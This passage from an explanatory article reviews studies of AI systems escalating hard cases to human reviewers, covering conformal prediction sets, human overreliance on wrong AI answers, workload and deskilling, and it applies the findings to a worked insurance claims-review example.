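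That second explanation would account for some of the difference from the wildlife study, where the AI handed over the whole question. An insurer that escalates one part of a claim and fills in the rest automatically puts its reviewers in a position closer to the clinicians'. Experience with AI may help. The rate of missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance.

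Both studies were online exercises with no patients or animals at stake. In the clinical study, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about estimates like those for CoDoC, which rely on decisions clinicians made without AI.

### Adding the AI's answer

In the wildlife study, showing people the AI's answer made them less accurate. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

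| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain the difference by how often people already agreed with the AI. People mostly agreed with its right answers before seeing them, so few changed their answer. Its wrong answers were on images that people also found confusing, and people followed the AI more when they were unsure of their own judgement.

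The harm therefore depends on how many of the escalated answers are wrong. Given these two effects, showing the AI's answer neither helps nor hurts when about 63% of its answers are right. In the experiment 50% were right, and in the insurer's queue 69% are, so showing the answer there would help slightly. A result from one queue may therefore not carry over to another, though the 63% figure itself isn't reliable for insurance claims. The clinical study was close to the worst case for showing the AI's scores, since Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and 89% of those were wrong.

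A reviewer who sees the AI's answer can fail in two ways, by approving a wrong one or by overturning a right one. If reviewers correct a share c of the wrong answers and overturn a share b of the right ones, the errors left in the insurer's queue are

620 · (1 − c) + 1,380 · b.

Reviewers who correct half of the wrong answers and overturn a tenth of the right ones leave 310 + 138 = 448 errors. Because the queue contains more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, review adds more errors than it removes once the share of right answers overturned is more than 45% of the share of wrong answers corrected. An insurer that trains its staff to challenge the AI should check both rates, since staff who correct more wrong answers may also overturn more right ones.

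People can still defer to an AI after reading the case themselves. The clinicians saw the AI's scores only after reading the patient's details, and the wrong scores still cut their accuracy by 12 points. Requiring them to record their own decision before seeing the scores would be a stronger safeguard, but they did not have to do this.

### Adding a prediction set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, to choose the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the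 conformal sets were shorter on average and varied in size with the AI's uncertainty.

People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than either of the other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. When the researchers repeated this test with slightly larger sets at the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

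This is good evidence that prediction sets help people who decide every case, but weaker evidence that they help with escalated cases. The advantage over the other groups was greatest when the set contained one answer, and a system that escalates by set size would never send those cases to a person. People without help also did worse on cases with larger sets, so the same cases were hard for the AI and for people.

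The AI alone was also more accurate than people with its help on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people with conformal sets. Sending every case to people would have lowered accuracy on those two tasks.

#### Making people choose from the set

Reviewers who may answer outside the prediction set can still be right when the set omits the correct answer, but they can also reject a set that contains it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, compared strict and lenient versions of a system using 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. The strict version made people choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and give a different answer.

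The strict version was more accurate at every competitive value of α, although it forces an error whenever the set omits the right answer. One likely reason is that the AI was more accurate (84.8%) than people working alone (76.0%). When a set contains only one answer, the person must choose it, so the AI in effect decides those cases. The restriction could lower accuracy if the reviewers are better than the AI.

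The same study used an algorithm that tries different values of α and keeps the one that gives people the highest accuracy. A large set rarely leaves out the right answer but gives the person more wrong answers to choose from, and on all but the easiest images people were more accurate with smaller sets. To save trials, the algorithm assumes that someone who picks wrongly from a set containing the right answer would also have picked wrongly from a larger one. The researchers can't verify this directly, but the algorithm performed well on the recorded answers.

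Making people choose from the set can also cause counterfactual harm, because the set may omit a correct answer they would have chosen. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, used conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. They found a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising average accuracy in data from two human-subject studies.

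#### Unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on images unlike those used to calibrate the AI. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs from a list of 1,000 possible labels. Software had added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of the photographs. People had either no help, the AI's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Only the top-one and top-ten answers came with the AI's confidence scores.

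The table shows people's accuracy on the altered images that were hard for the AI.

| Average set size | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The prediction sets did better than the other two displays because they grew when the AI was uncertain. They contained the right label for 90% of these images, while the top ten contained it for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. But for the second group, people with no help did as well as people with a set of 91 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the predictions might be better in such cases.

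On altered images that were easy for the AI, prediction sets had the lowest accuracy of the three displays, at 80% compared with 90% for the top answer. An insurer that switched every screen to prediction sets to prepare for unusual claims could therefore lose accuracy on easier ones.

The right label was in the set for 90% of the hard altered images, but people chose it for only about half. This gap matters for any guarantee that assumes a reliable helper, as KnowNo's does. A robot's users would probably do better, because choosing between two bowls is much easier than finding one label among dozens. But the 90% figure was higher than in other samples of altered images, where coverage tended to stay around 80%, and a different kind of shift could reduce coverage further.

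### Whether coverage is the right goal

None of these experiments explains why a reviewer should want 90% or 95% coverage in particular. Hullman, Wu, Xie, Guo and Gelman discuss this problem in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). A reviewer has to choose one action and live with its consequences, which a coverage level does not reflect. They argue that the best way to use a conformal set is not fully defined, because the set does not determine which option in it the reviewer should choose.

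Suppose an answer needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. On one claim, the AI gives "pay in full" a probability of 0.60 and "pay in part" 0.40. On another, it gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Both claims get the same set, which contains both answers. If overpaying costs 100 and underpaying costs 40, the expected costs are as follows.

| Claim | Cost of paying in full | Cost of paying in part | Better choice |
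|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 40 | 24 | Pay in part |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 20 | 32 | Pay in full |

A reviewer who sees only the set can't tell the two claims apart, so the set has no value here. If the claims are equally common, the best single policy is to pay both in part, at an average cost of 28. A reviewer who sees accurate probabilities can choose correctly each time, which lowers the average cost to 22, a saving of 6 per claim.

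This is a small version of the benchmark that Hullman and colleagues propose. Researchers first calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with each kind of information, given the actual costs. They can then tell whether people do badly because a display leaves out useful information or because they use the information poorly. The benchmark also has to account for what reviewers know and the AI does not, such as what a customer said on the phone. A prediction set might help the reviewer tell the two claims apart when combined with that knowledge, or it might only repeat what the reviewer already knew.

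The example assumes that the insurer wants the lowest average cost and has accurate probabilities, which AI systems often don't provide. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker with a different goal, who wants to limit the loss that will be exceeded only with some small probability α, which finance calls value at risk. The paper proves that prediction sets are the optimal way to express uncertainty for this goal.

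Their rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome, among the answers in the set, is least bad. On both claims above, paying in full could cost 100 and paying in part could cost at most 40, so a cautious insurer pays in part. If the sets contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, the loss exceeds 40 on at most 5% of claims. This caution raises the average cost from 22 to 28.

The two positions are compatible because one concerns average losses and the other concerns rare large losses. Kiyani and colleagues also answer the complaint about arbitrary sets by building each set from the losses associated with the available actions. However, their guarantee holds only if the reviewer follows the worst-case rule. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people could choose any answer, and between 1% and 8% of answers came from outside the conformal set.

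Researchers can also build prediction sets based on people's measured accuracy. Noorani and colleagues describe an earlier greedy algorithm whose sets made people more accurate than standard conformal sets did.

### Workload, rare errors and loss of skill

Escalated cases take longer to review, so the escalation rate understates the work that remains. Bondi and colleagues estimated that a wildlife project would have to check about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. But the 302 hours assume 10 seconds for every image, and they estimated that an easy image takes about 1 second. If easy images took that long, checking everything would take about 33 hours, so the AI would remove 99% of the images but about 91% of the work. If the insurer's escalated claims take three times as long as the others, sending 20% of claims to people leaves 43%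 of the original reviewing time.

Prediction sets do not reliably save time either. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with conformal sets were significantly faster than people with no help on only one task, classifying names. Zhang and colleagues' participants took slightly longer when they saw a prediction set or ten suggested answers than when they saw no suggestions.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely occur. In a laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If claims reviewers behave similarly, escalation has an advantage over checking every claim, because the AI is wrong on 31% of escalated claims but only 10% of all claims. Raising the threshold to 0.98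 would lower the error rate among escalated claims to 18%. Only 5% of the decisions the AI makes on its own are wrong, so people auditing a random sample of them may miss more of the errors and report an error rate that is too low.

The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the new system needed 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. This shows that a score can direct human attention well in a working clinic. But the software also marked suspicious areas on some scans, so the trial can't separate the effect of directing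 attention from that of the marks. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test letting the AI decide alone.

Evidence on loss of skill is thinner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to spot growths. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. The doctors also used the AI as an assistant, rather than receiving only the cases it couldn't decide. A claims handler who received only such cases would keep practising on hard claims but might lose a sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

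The insurer can reduce this risk by mixing its random audits into the same queue without marking them. It can also measure h directly by adding claims for which experts have already established the right decision. With 200 such claims, chosen to match the escalated ones, and a true reviewer error rate of 16.8%, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points of the true rate, or roughly 100 errors either way on 2,000 escalated claims.
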